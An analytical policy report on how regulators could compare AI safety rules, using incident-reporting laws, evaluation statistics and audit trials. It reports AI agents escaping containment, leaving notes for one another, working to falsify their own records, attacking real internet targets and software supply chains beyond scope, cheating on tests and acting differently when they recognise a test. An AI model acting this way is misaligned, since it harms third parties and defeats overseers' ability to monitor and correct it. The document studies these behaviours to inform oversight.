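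Illinois copied most of California's text. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred, and the reports will go to a new state office. Under the European code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident. These reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities and aren't public, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met its deadline.

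If the attack had been reportable everywhere, and each deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI realised its agents were probably involved, reports would have been due in New York by 23 July, in the European Union by 25 July and in California by 4 August, all after the attack had ended. Counting from an earlier date would have made more difference. If staff had treated the 27 June alert as a reportable incident, a 72-hour rule would have required them to warn officials by 30 June, eight days before agents set up the message board they used in the attack. Under California's 15-day rule, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the break-in.

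OpenAI said in September that there was no "clear standard for how to report misalignment", its term for AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not set. The Next Web pointed out that the company had signed the European code, which has such a standard. OpenAI's complaint is still partly fair, because the code's deadlines apply to serious breaches and serious harm. They offer little guidance on an agent that tries to escape and fails, or one that fills an abandoned wiki with messages.

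None of the three American states has to share its reports with the others, and California's first summary isn't due until 2027. The best available figure, the 80 losses of control, became public through a lawsuit. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to YAC News, he complained that OpenAI responded with a 14-page letter and no documents.

The lawsuit could affect what companies report in future. Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Part of the case is that OpenAI hid most of its incidents, so a company might respond by publishing all of its own, or it might decide to write down as little as possible. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

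Wijk and colleagues faced the same tension. They admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it set the period they examined, which excluded the earlier incidents in training. METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. The investigation was much more independent than a company's account of itself, but much less independent than a government inquiry into a plane crash.

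### What incident databases can count

Several organisations collect AI incidents from public sources. The AI Incident Database relies on published reports that people submit, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on the news. Both are useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of harm, but they can't measure how often models fail, because they miss incidents that companies keep private and don't record how much people use each model.

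Automated summaries introduce errors of their own. The OECD entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), which software wrote from a news article, covers the breach of Hugging Face but adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. That may be literally true, since the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, but a reader could easily conclude that the attack stayed inside the company. A researcher sorting incidents by whether they spread could misclassify this one.

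Incident counts can mislead when companies differ in openness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published reports on its models and only three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is probably higher because it described more incidents in documents METR could read, not because its models misbehave seven times as often. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases.

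Investigators also need information that news articles rarely contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and which records developers should keep for investigators. An agent's written reasoning can help show why it acted as it did, and the paper also stresses the role of tools. In one of its examples, a user gave an agent access to a computer, and the agent made changes that left the computer unusable. An investigator who knew only that the computer broke could not tell whether to blame the model, the tool or the user's instructions.

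METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. This would make the data much more complete, but regulators could compare companies only if all the companies used the same definitions.

### Would a large failure have smaller ones before it?

Better records help prevent a catastrophe only if some of the recorded incidents resemble it. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. They argue that organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and seldom trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If so, a dangerous flaw would usually show up first where it could do little harm.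 They expect accidents and misuse, but think that societies can absorb most of these if they invest in resilience, and that companies can control AI through ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even if AI systems have many small failures and engineers fix them all, this would not show that the same methods will work on a system strong enough to overpower people. In their view, engineers can study and correct a system only while it is too weak to do that, but what matters is how it behaves once it is strong enough. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. A system that understands its situation may also have reason to behave well until it no longer needs to.

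Much of the Hugging Face record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Smaller failures of the same kind came first, and agents had exchanged notes and reached the internet more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while Bonta called it predictable. Both companies recovered, and some of the remedies are ordinary security practice, such as not giving thousands of agents the same password.

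But slow adoption, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, offered no protection here. The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. It could break into another company without any outside organization adopting it first. Gradual adoption may still prevent many accidents among customers, but it does little about models that escape while their developer is testing them.

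Other parts of the record fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view better. In early July OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and within days agents had found others. Agents also worked on ways to falsify their own records. After Mythos 5 began its attack, Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even by telling it that real people were involved. These incidents suggest that fixing a visible fault may not remove the behaviour that exploited it.

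None of it shows that the agents were hiding a plan for later. Wijk and colleagues could read much of the agents' reasoning, which was mostly about passing the test. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, though the outside investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

The events of 2026 do little to settle the dispute, because both sides would have expected something like them. Suppose someone who started undecided thinks an incident like the Hugging Face attack had a 90% chance of happening by now if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and an 80% chance if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. That person should now be about 53% confident in Narayanan and Kapoor. If the two percentages were swapped, they should be about 53% confident in Yudkowsky and Soares instead. The two theories differ most about models that could defeat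 every safeguard around them, and nobody has seen such a model fail.

Even a large drop in recorded incidents would be ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI records 80 losses of control one year and 20 the next, with the same amount of testing. Its agents may have escaped three quarters less often, or just as often while hiding three quarters of the cases. Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor would find the first explanation more natural, while readers of Yudkowsky and Soares would worry about the second. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need records that the agents could not alter.

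## Can tests of AI models predict failures outside the test?

Testers can give an AI model the same task hundreds of times, watch every run, and store the records where the model can't reach them. Evaluations can therefore produce far more data than incident reports do. Regulators can use the results as leading indicators, which are measurements meant to predict how likely a harm is before it happens. Whether regulators can also use them to compare rules depends on predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts the outcome it stands for.

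### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as answer questions about viruses or break into a simulated company network. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, for example, whether it stays within the limits of its task. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests.

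These tests help to assess different steps that lead to harm. In the earlier example, criminals made two serious attempts a year to misuse a model, its safeguards failed one time in 20, and the authorities failed to stop the attack one time in 10. A safeguard test helps to estimate how often safeguards fail. A capability test helps to estimate how many attempts are serious, because a capable model may help amateurs who would otherwise have made no progress. A propensity test matters most for accidents that an agent causes without a criminal's involvement. Testing a model doesn't show how many people want to misuse it or how well the authorities would respond.

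A capability test shows the minimum a model can do, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better software tools, a human helper or more computing power. When the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, published the results of its hardest hacking test in December 2026, it stressed that they did not show the models' upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so two laboratories with different limits could give the same model different scores.

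How much a safeguard reduces misuse depends on who the attackers are. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The department calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The risk of misuse probably didn't fall 40-fold, because a few extra hours might deter a casual attacker but would hardly hinder a criminal group with a month to spend.

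### What a stand-in has to do

Tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons stood in for harm under the Montreal Protocol. A test score can do the same in a comparison of AI rules only if it meets three conditions.

It has to move with the outcome. Models that appear more dangerous in the test must, on average, cause more harm in use.

A rule also has to affect the test score in the same way as it affects the outcome. Suppose rule B makes companies add a filter that halves the number of successful attacks on their safeguards in tests. If criminals respond by downloading a foreign model without a filter, the score improves but the harm stays the same. A score can fail this condition even if it correlates with harm across existing models, since the correlation may only reflect newer models being better at everything.

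Finally, the measure has to stay reliable once it becomes a target. When a law attaches a penalty to a score, a company has a reason to improve the score in the easiest way, such as by training its model on questions that resemble the test. The tonnage of chlorofluorocarbons was fairly safe from this, because a factory could lie about its production but couldn't reduce the actual tonnage without making less of the chemical.

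### A virology exam and a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) contains practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the full test as having 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Beam's developer tested its model only on the other 107, so Beam's score isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

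Frontier models have outperformed experts on tests of this kind, which has led to fears that they could help a beginner make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test.

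The participants had to teach themselves to do tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was of a type not known to cause disease. The study mainly measured how many completed all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial couldn't estimate the effect of AI precisely. The 95% interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

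Other results suggest that the models helped a little. With AI, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% without it, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

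Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the exam and laboratory results differed so much. First, experts write the exam questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong. For example, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences. Second, the participants may have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used AI more were no better at growing cells, so extra practice may not have been enough.

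The trial shows that a model's expert-level exam score isn't enough to conclude that a beginner using it can do the work, but the score could still be a useful indicator. Hong and colleagues compared people with and without access to the models, so they didn't test predictive validity, which is whether models with higher scores help more. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the trial with models of different abilities and many more people. If AI multiplied the 6.6% success rate for the three central tasks by 1.4, a trial would need about 3,000 participants to detect the effect reliably, roughly 20 times as many as took part.

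The result will also become outdated quickly, because it applies to the models of mid-2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still working. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, since people will get better at using AI and companies will build tools on top of it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a stronger claim in December 2025, when it announced that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. That could be true of single tasks, such as growing cells, but the trial provides little evidence that it is true of the whole sequence.

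### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which were supposed to attack only simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, in which agents went after real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

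If the runs had been independent, two equally prone models would show a gap that large only about 2% of the time. But one agent left messages on a public website with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. The 21% may therefore reflect one unusual episode more than Mythos 5's usual behavior.

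The set-up of the exercise also affected the results. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agents couldn't solve the task by permitted means. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't. But AISI acknowledges that nobody had specifically told the agents not to exploit the open internet or deceive people. It can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

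In September AISI published results from a simulation that tested whether AI models would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 in none.

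OpenAI's own tests ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order. In one of them, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic office work.

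Both sets of results could be correct, because Astra may be more careful in most situations but more dangerous in the one AISI created. The automatic replies in AISI's simulation may also have contributed to the difference. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person in a real office might have refused. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Still, a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have thought Astra the safer model, and would have thought the opposite after seeing only AISI's.

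### From comparing models to comparing rules

Attack rates like these are high enough to measure quickly. To tell whether a rule had halved a rate of 29.2%, testers would need only about 125 runs under each rule, by the same statistical standards that required 4,500 years of data on catastrophes.

But a run "under rule A" is hard to define. California, New York and Illinois all get the same Astra, so testing it separately for each state would be pointless.

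Testers can compare rules more directly when a rule requires something they can add or remove. For example, AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. This suggests that a rule requiring companies to state an agent's limits explicitly would not be enough on its own.

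Few of the duties in SB 53 and its copies can be switched on and off in a test. Protection for whistleblowers might make a company safer over several years, but a tester can't apply it for 125 runs and remove it for another 125. The same goes for published frameworks and yearly audits. A regulator who judged rules only by such tests would favour technical requirements, whether or not they did the most good.

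As with near-misses, even a technical rule could reduce the count without reducing the danger if it stopped only attacks that software maintainers would have caught anyway. In AISI's July exercise, for example, a maintainer of a real software project spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

### From a thousand runs to a million uses

Many of the worst failures would be far rarer than 29%. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Frontier models process billions of requests a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), so a test will usually be much smaller than the use it is supposed to predict.

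Jones and colleagues found a way to get more information from a test that finds no failures. A model's answers to the same question can vary, so a question it usually refuses might produce dangerous instructions once in 100,000 tries. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. For a specific dangerous answer, they could calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

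Much of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes, describes how the record in a sample grows as the sample gets bigger. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues' method assumes that, when n is large:

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

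Here ln is the natural logarithm, and C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p(n) by the same fraction.

Suppose testers find that one question in 100 has more than a 1 in 10^6 chance of eliciting a failure, and one in 1,000 has more than a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Testers can multiply by the same fraction again to estimate the chance for larger samples than they have tested.

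| Number of questions | Typical elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But the worst of a million questions is forecast to produce the dangerous answer about one time in 15. Small risks also accumulate across questions. If 10,000 questions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

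Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on the company's models. They asked about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used small samples of questions to forecast how risky the riskiest question in a larger sample would be. When they used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, whereas those from a simpler method based on a bell curve were too low 72% of the time.

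A forecast within a factor of ten is accurate enough to warn a company that its model will fail in use even though it passed every test, but too imprecise to compare rules A and B, whose risks differ by a factor of two. Errors that affect both rules equally would cancel out in the comparison, but much of the error is chance because each forecast depends on only ten questions.

The largest samples in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, still far short of billions of requests. The method also assumes that people will ask the same sorts of questions after release as testers asked before. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary users, but criminals change their questions when a safeguard blocks the old ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not test it.

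### Why scores are hard to compare

Any forecast from a test assumes the model would behave the same way outside it. But models can sometimes tell they are in a test, and may then act differently. According to Help Net Security, AISI considers this the main limitation of its simulated attacks. OpenAI mentions the same problem with its own tests of behaviour.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of runs when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor recognises 90%, they will measure 1%. A government that introduced a new rule between the two models might credit that rule with the fivefold drop, although both models are equally dangerous in use.

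The error can also go the other way, because an agent might attack a network more readily if it thinks the exercise is a game. AISI could not establish when or to what extent its agents in July understood that their targets were real.

Testers also have to decide how to score cheating, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete a task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its hacking tests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of them. If a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, completes 13 by cheating and fails the other 37, its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 63% if it counts as success and 57% if the testers leave those 13 tasks out.

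Even a single organisation can get different results for the same model. METR summarises a model's ability as its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It has reported three incompatible time horizons for one model. If a regulator could choose among such figures after seeing them, the choice could determine which of two rules looked better.

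Tests also stop being informative once every new model passes them. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately including a way to break in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. If models developed under two different rules both succeeded every time, testers could learn nothing about the rules from the success rates, but they could still compare costs. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

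It is also unclear how closely Zero Energy resembles a real target. It had no human defenders, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). So nobody knows whether the test was easier or harder than attacking a real network.

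When a test becomes too easy, someone has to replace it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it sensibly built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. But if a law had set a limit on ExploitBench scores, legislators would have had to choose between a test that no longer worked and a new one written by the company they were regulating.

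### Turning scores into an estimate of risk

No single test covers every step from a model to a catastrophe, so researchers have looked for ways to combine tests. One way is the safety case, a kind of document that Britain has long required for offshore installations. AISI defines a safety case for AI as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and in 2025 it published an example of a safety case based on safeguards against misuse.

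In an argument from inability, a developer might claim that attackers would gain little from its model. The developer would describe the attacks that matter, show that the model fails tests of the skills they require, and argue that the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. A critic can challenge any of these steps. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy could have been part of such an argument, but nobody could reuse that argument once the model's successor succeeded. For more capable models, developers have to argue from safeguards or from the model's behaviour, and the evidence for those arguments is weaker.

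Quantitative risk models also put numbers on the steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025. Analysts choose representative scenarios, such as a criminal group using AI to attack small businesses, and divide each into steps. They estimate how often each step would succeed without AI, use test scores to judge how much AI changes that, and combine the results into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

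This resembles the event trees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to score its precursors, with test scores in place of equipment failure rates. Unlike an equipment failure rate, a test score isn't a probability, so someone has to decide what a rise from 40% to 80% on a hacking test means for a criminal's chance of success. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers still find it difficult to connect test results to real-world harm. Where past data are scarce, analysts may have to ask experts, and there is little research on the limits of doing so for frontier AI.

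The experts' recent record isn't reassuring. Specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners. They expected 12% of the participants in Hong and colleagues' study to complete the central tasks without AI and 27% to do so with it, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. AISI, by contrast, underestimated AI when it expected Zero Energy to last through 2026.

Suppose two experts start from the earlier estimate of 0.01 catastrophes a year, and a new model then scores twice as high on a hacking test. One expects twice as many serious attempts and raises the estimate to 0.02. The other expects only 10% more attempts and raises it to 0.011. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single number can hide this kind of uncertainty and appear more precise than it is.

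The two experts could still agree about some rules. If rule B halves the chance that safeguards fail, it halves both estimates, to 0.01 and 0.0055, so they can both prefer B without settling their argument about attackers. But they would have to settle it if one of them thought B's stronger safeguards would only drive criminals to another model.

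## How could rules be compared before a catastrophe?

Before frontier AI, regulators had already faced technologies that were too dangerous to learn about through accidents. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite some close calls. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, damage to the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, and recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. They found the parts of a workable method, although they had expected to find that the government had done a bad job. No single case used the whole method.

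Regulators who follow this method first set cautious protections against the worst outcome, because they don't yet know how likely it is. They then reduce the uncertainty by testing deliberately and watching early experience, starting with the most important questions, and they tighten or relax the protections as they learn more. They still learn from errors, but the protections are meant to keep those errors survivable.

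Recombinant DNA research came closest to the full method. In the mid-1970s people feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and cause an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, prohibited six classes of experiments and required containment for the rest. Researchers then deliberately tested worst cases, mainly with the bacterium that most experiments used, and found no serious danger. Thousands of experiments also caused no known illness. The agency gradually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

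Nuclear rules became stricter over the same period. Regulators at first relied on a strong building around each reactor to contain the worst credible accident. By the late 1960s reactors had become too large for anyone to guarantee containment, so regulators had to prevent every sequence of faults that might melt a core. They couldn't learn enough by deliberately melting one, because a meltdown can take many courses and a single test would show only one. Morone and Woodhouse think nuclear and gene-splicing rules moved in opposite directions mainly because gene splicing was easier to contain and test.

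An obvious weakness in their evidence is that they chose technologies that had not yet caused an American catastrophe. They accept that luck explains part of the record, and five cases can't show how often the same method would fail. Lowrance pointed out in a review, *And Grappling With Its Risks*, that the book first appeared in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

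Frontier AI is easier to test than a reactor because testers can run a model hundreds of times. But OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox in July 2026, so regulators can't take containment for granted the way the gene-splicing rules did.

### Planted faults and drills

Before a catastrophe, a regulator could compare rules by having an inspector plant faults on purpose and counting how many the companies report. The main problem with counting near-misses is that no one knows the total, but the inspector knows how many faults were planted. Suppose companies under rule A report 15 of 50 planted faults and companies under rule B report 40. The inspector can estimate reporting rates of about 30% and 80%, and adjust the numbers of real near-misses accordingly. These estimates are rough. For rule A, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

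For an AI company, a planted fault might be a harmless program that behaves like an escaping agent, for example by trying to reach a forbidden address. The inspector would measure the time until the first alert, the decision to stop the test, and the report to officials. All three matter because timing only the first alert would have missed the weakness at OpenAI, where one team found the agents' notes but the incident managers still hadn't been told six weeks later.

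Regulators can also hold drills in which a company has to withdraw a model, and measure how long it takes before the last copy stops working. Morone and Woodhouse recommend simulated emergencies because people can make mistakes in them and try again, as pilots and air traffic controllers do in training. After OpenAI realised that its agents were probably involved in the Hugging Face attack, it took up to five days to stop all training and use of the research model behind the attack. Drills could show whether companies shut models down faster under a rule that requires a rehearsed shutdown plan. A company could practise on a copy with simulated users, so that hospitals and other customers don't lose a service they depend on. Drills can't help a company recall weights that it has published or that thieves have stolen, and a model that doesn't resist shutdown in a drill might still resist a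 real one.

Cost and delay are the easiest effects to compare, because a rule that delays every release by three weeks does so whether or not a catastrophe happens. Morone and Woodhouse cite estimates that seat belts cost $80,000 per life saved, while a device to control hydrogen in nuclear reactors cost $3 billion per life saved. They argue that regulators should deal with gaps that large before worrying about fine distinctions. For rare catastrophes, however, the costs are measured but the number of lives saved is estimated from a model of the risk.

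### Forty defects against twenty-five

Auditing is the clearest difference between the American frontier laws and one of the easiest to test. Suppose a regulator wants to compare a narrow audit, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, with a broad audit, which looks for any serious weakness. The regulator copies companies' safety records and plants defects in the copies, such as a missing test result or a switched-off monitoring tool. Each kind of audit is tested on 50 defects. The broad audits find 40 and the narrow audits find 25.

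The detection rates are 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points. If p and q are the two rates and n is the number of defects in each group, the 95% margin of error for the gap is approximately:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + q × (1 − q) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.0032 + 0.005) = 0.18

The true gap is therefore probably between 12 and 48 points. If the two kinds of audit were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large only two or three times in 1,000. By the same standards that required 68 catastrophes, detecting such a difference would take about 39 defects in each group. The regulator could finish the trial in months without putting the companies under different laws.

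The calculation assumes that auditors find or miss each defect independently, but an auditor who doesn't understand monitoring tools will miss every defect that involves one. If each audit covers m defects, and the results within an audit have a correlation of r, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × r). With ten defects in each audit and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the plausible range for the gap runs from −4 to 64 points. The regulator could then no longer rule out that the narrow audits are just as good. The regulator would do better to spread the defects over many auditors than to give a few auditors more defects each.

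It should also check whether different auditors find the same defects. Suppose two narrow auditors examine the same records and each finds 25 of the 50 defects. If each finds a random 25, they will find about 37 between them. If they both find the same 25, the second audit adds nothing, and the method probably has a blind spot. The records should also include many sound entries, because otherwise an auditor could find every planted defect by objecting to everything.

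The trial cannot show how much either audit reduces the risk of catastrophe, because it cannot measure how much of that risk comes from defects like the planted ones. The table below shows the case where companies fix every defect that auditors find and all defects of the planted kind are equally dangerous.

| Share of the risk from defects like the planted ones | Risk left after broad audits | Risk left after narrow audits | Advantage of broad audits |
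|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20% | 50% | 60% less risk |
| Half | 60% | 75% | 20% less risk |
| A tenth | 92% | 95% | 3% less risk |

The regulator can plant only the kinds of defect that somebody has thought of. If the next catastrophe comes from something new, both kinds of audit may miss it.

Companies will also learn to look for whatever the regulator counts. If penalties depend on finding planted faults, a company may train its staff to recognise them, or build a monitoring tool that detects little else. The regulator can make this harder by changing the faults every time and keeping them secret. It can also compare the results with how the company handles real incidents. A company that catches planted faults within an hour but takes six weeks to pass on a real warning has probably prepared only for the test.

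Harsh penalties could discourage safety improvements. According to Morone and Woodhouse, many people in the nuclear industry were afraid to propose safer designs because opponents would use the proposals to argue that existing reactors were unsafe, and regulators might then order expensive changes to all of them. A regulator might therefore publish each company's test results but penalize only companies that refuse to fix the problems the tests reveal.

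### A common minimum with variation above it

Planted faults and drills can supply evidence, but they don't limit the damage while regulators collect it. One way to limit the damage is to set a minimum standard for every jurisdiction and let rules vary only above it, as Representative Trahan proposed for American states. This makes it somewhat more reasonable to assume that harm stays where the rule applies, because the minimum can exclude the rules most likely to let harm spread across borders, though some harm could still cross them.

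Suppose that a catastrophe in any one of ten jurisdictions affects all ten. Nine have rules that allow a 0.5% chance of one each year, and the tenth has a rule that allows 5%. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere within ten years is 62%. If a common minimum standard lowers the tenth jurisdiction's annual chance to 1%, the ten-year chance falls to 42%. The jurisdictions can still compare rules that allow 0.5% with rules that allow 1%.

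The drawback of a common minimum is that nobody can find out what happens below it. If one of its requirements is useless, every jurisdiction still bears the burden, and none can drop it to see whether anything changes. Drills and planted faults could show that some requirements are useless, but they can't test those that work slowly, such as protection for whistleblowers.

A government may also set the minimum too early and lock in the wrong rule. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that early choices shape later ones, as the technical decisions behind the internet did. They also found that developers were starting to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, not only during training. SB 53 and its copies define frontier models by the computing power used in training. A national minimum with the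 same threshold could miss dangerous models that need less training, and would be harder to change than one state's law. The report therefore recommends that lawmakers plan from the start to update such thresholds or replace the metric itself.

A minimum standard that requires companies to run tests, report incidents and take part in drills is less likely to entrench a mistake than one that prescribes a single safeguard. But it also gives less protection, because a company could report a danger accurately and go ahead anyway. For the few outcomes that would be irreversible, a minimum standard probably has to include some firm limits, even if later evidence shows that they were too strict.

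### Small steps and expiry dates

Staged release keeps errors small by giving a new model to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. This partly satisfies the assumption that governments can reverse a decision and its effects, because a company can withdraw a model from 1,000 users more easily than from 100 million.

The rule of three shows how large each stage can be. If one stage passes without a failure and the next is g times as large, the next could produce up to about 3 × g failures. Doubling the number of uses could therefore produce up to about six failures, and multiplying it by ten could produce up to about 30. A regulator that knows how many failures of a given kind society can tolerate can use that number to calculate the size of the next stage. If society can tolerate none, gradual release can't make the model safe enough, and the evidence has to come from another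 source.

The company and the regulator should agree on the conditions for stopping before the first stage begins. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and a written limit would have taken that decision away from them. However, fixed limits will sometimes stop a release because of a false alarm, and every stage delays the benefits for everyone still waiting. The stages must also include use inside the company, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

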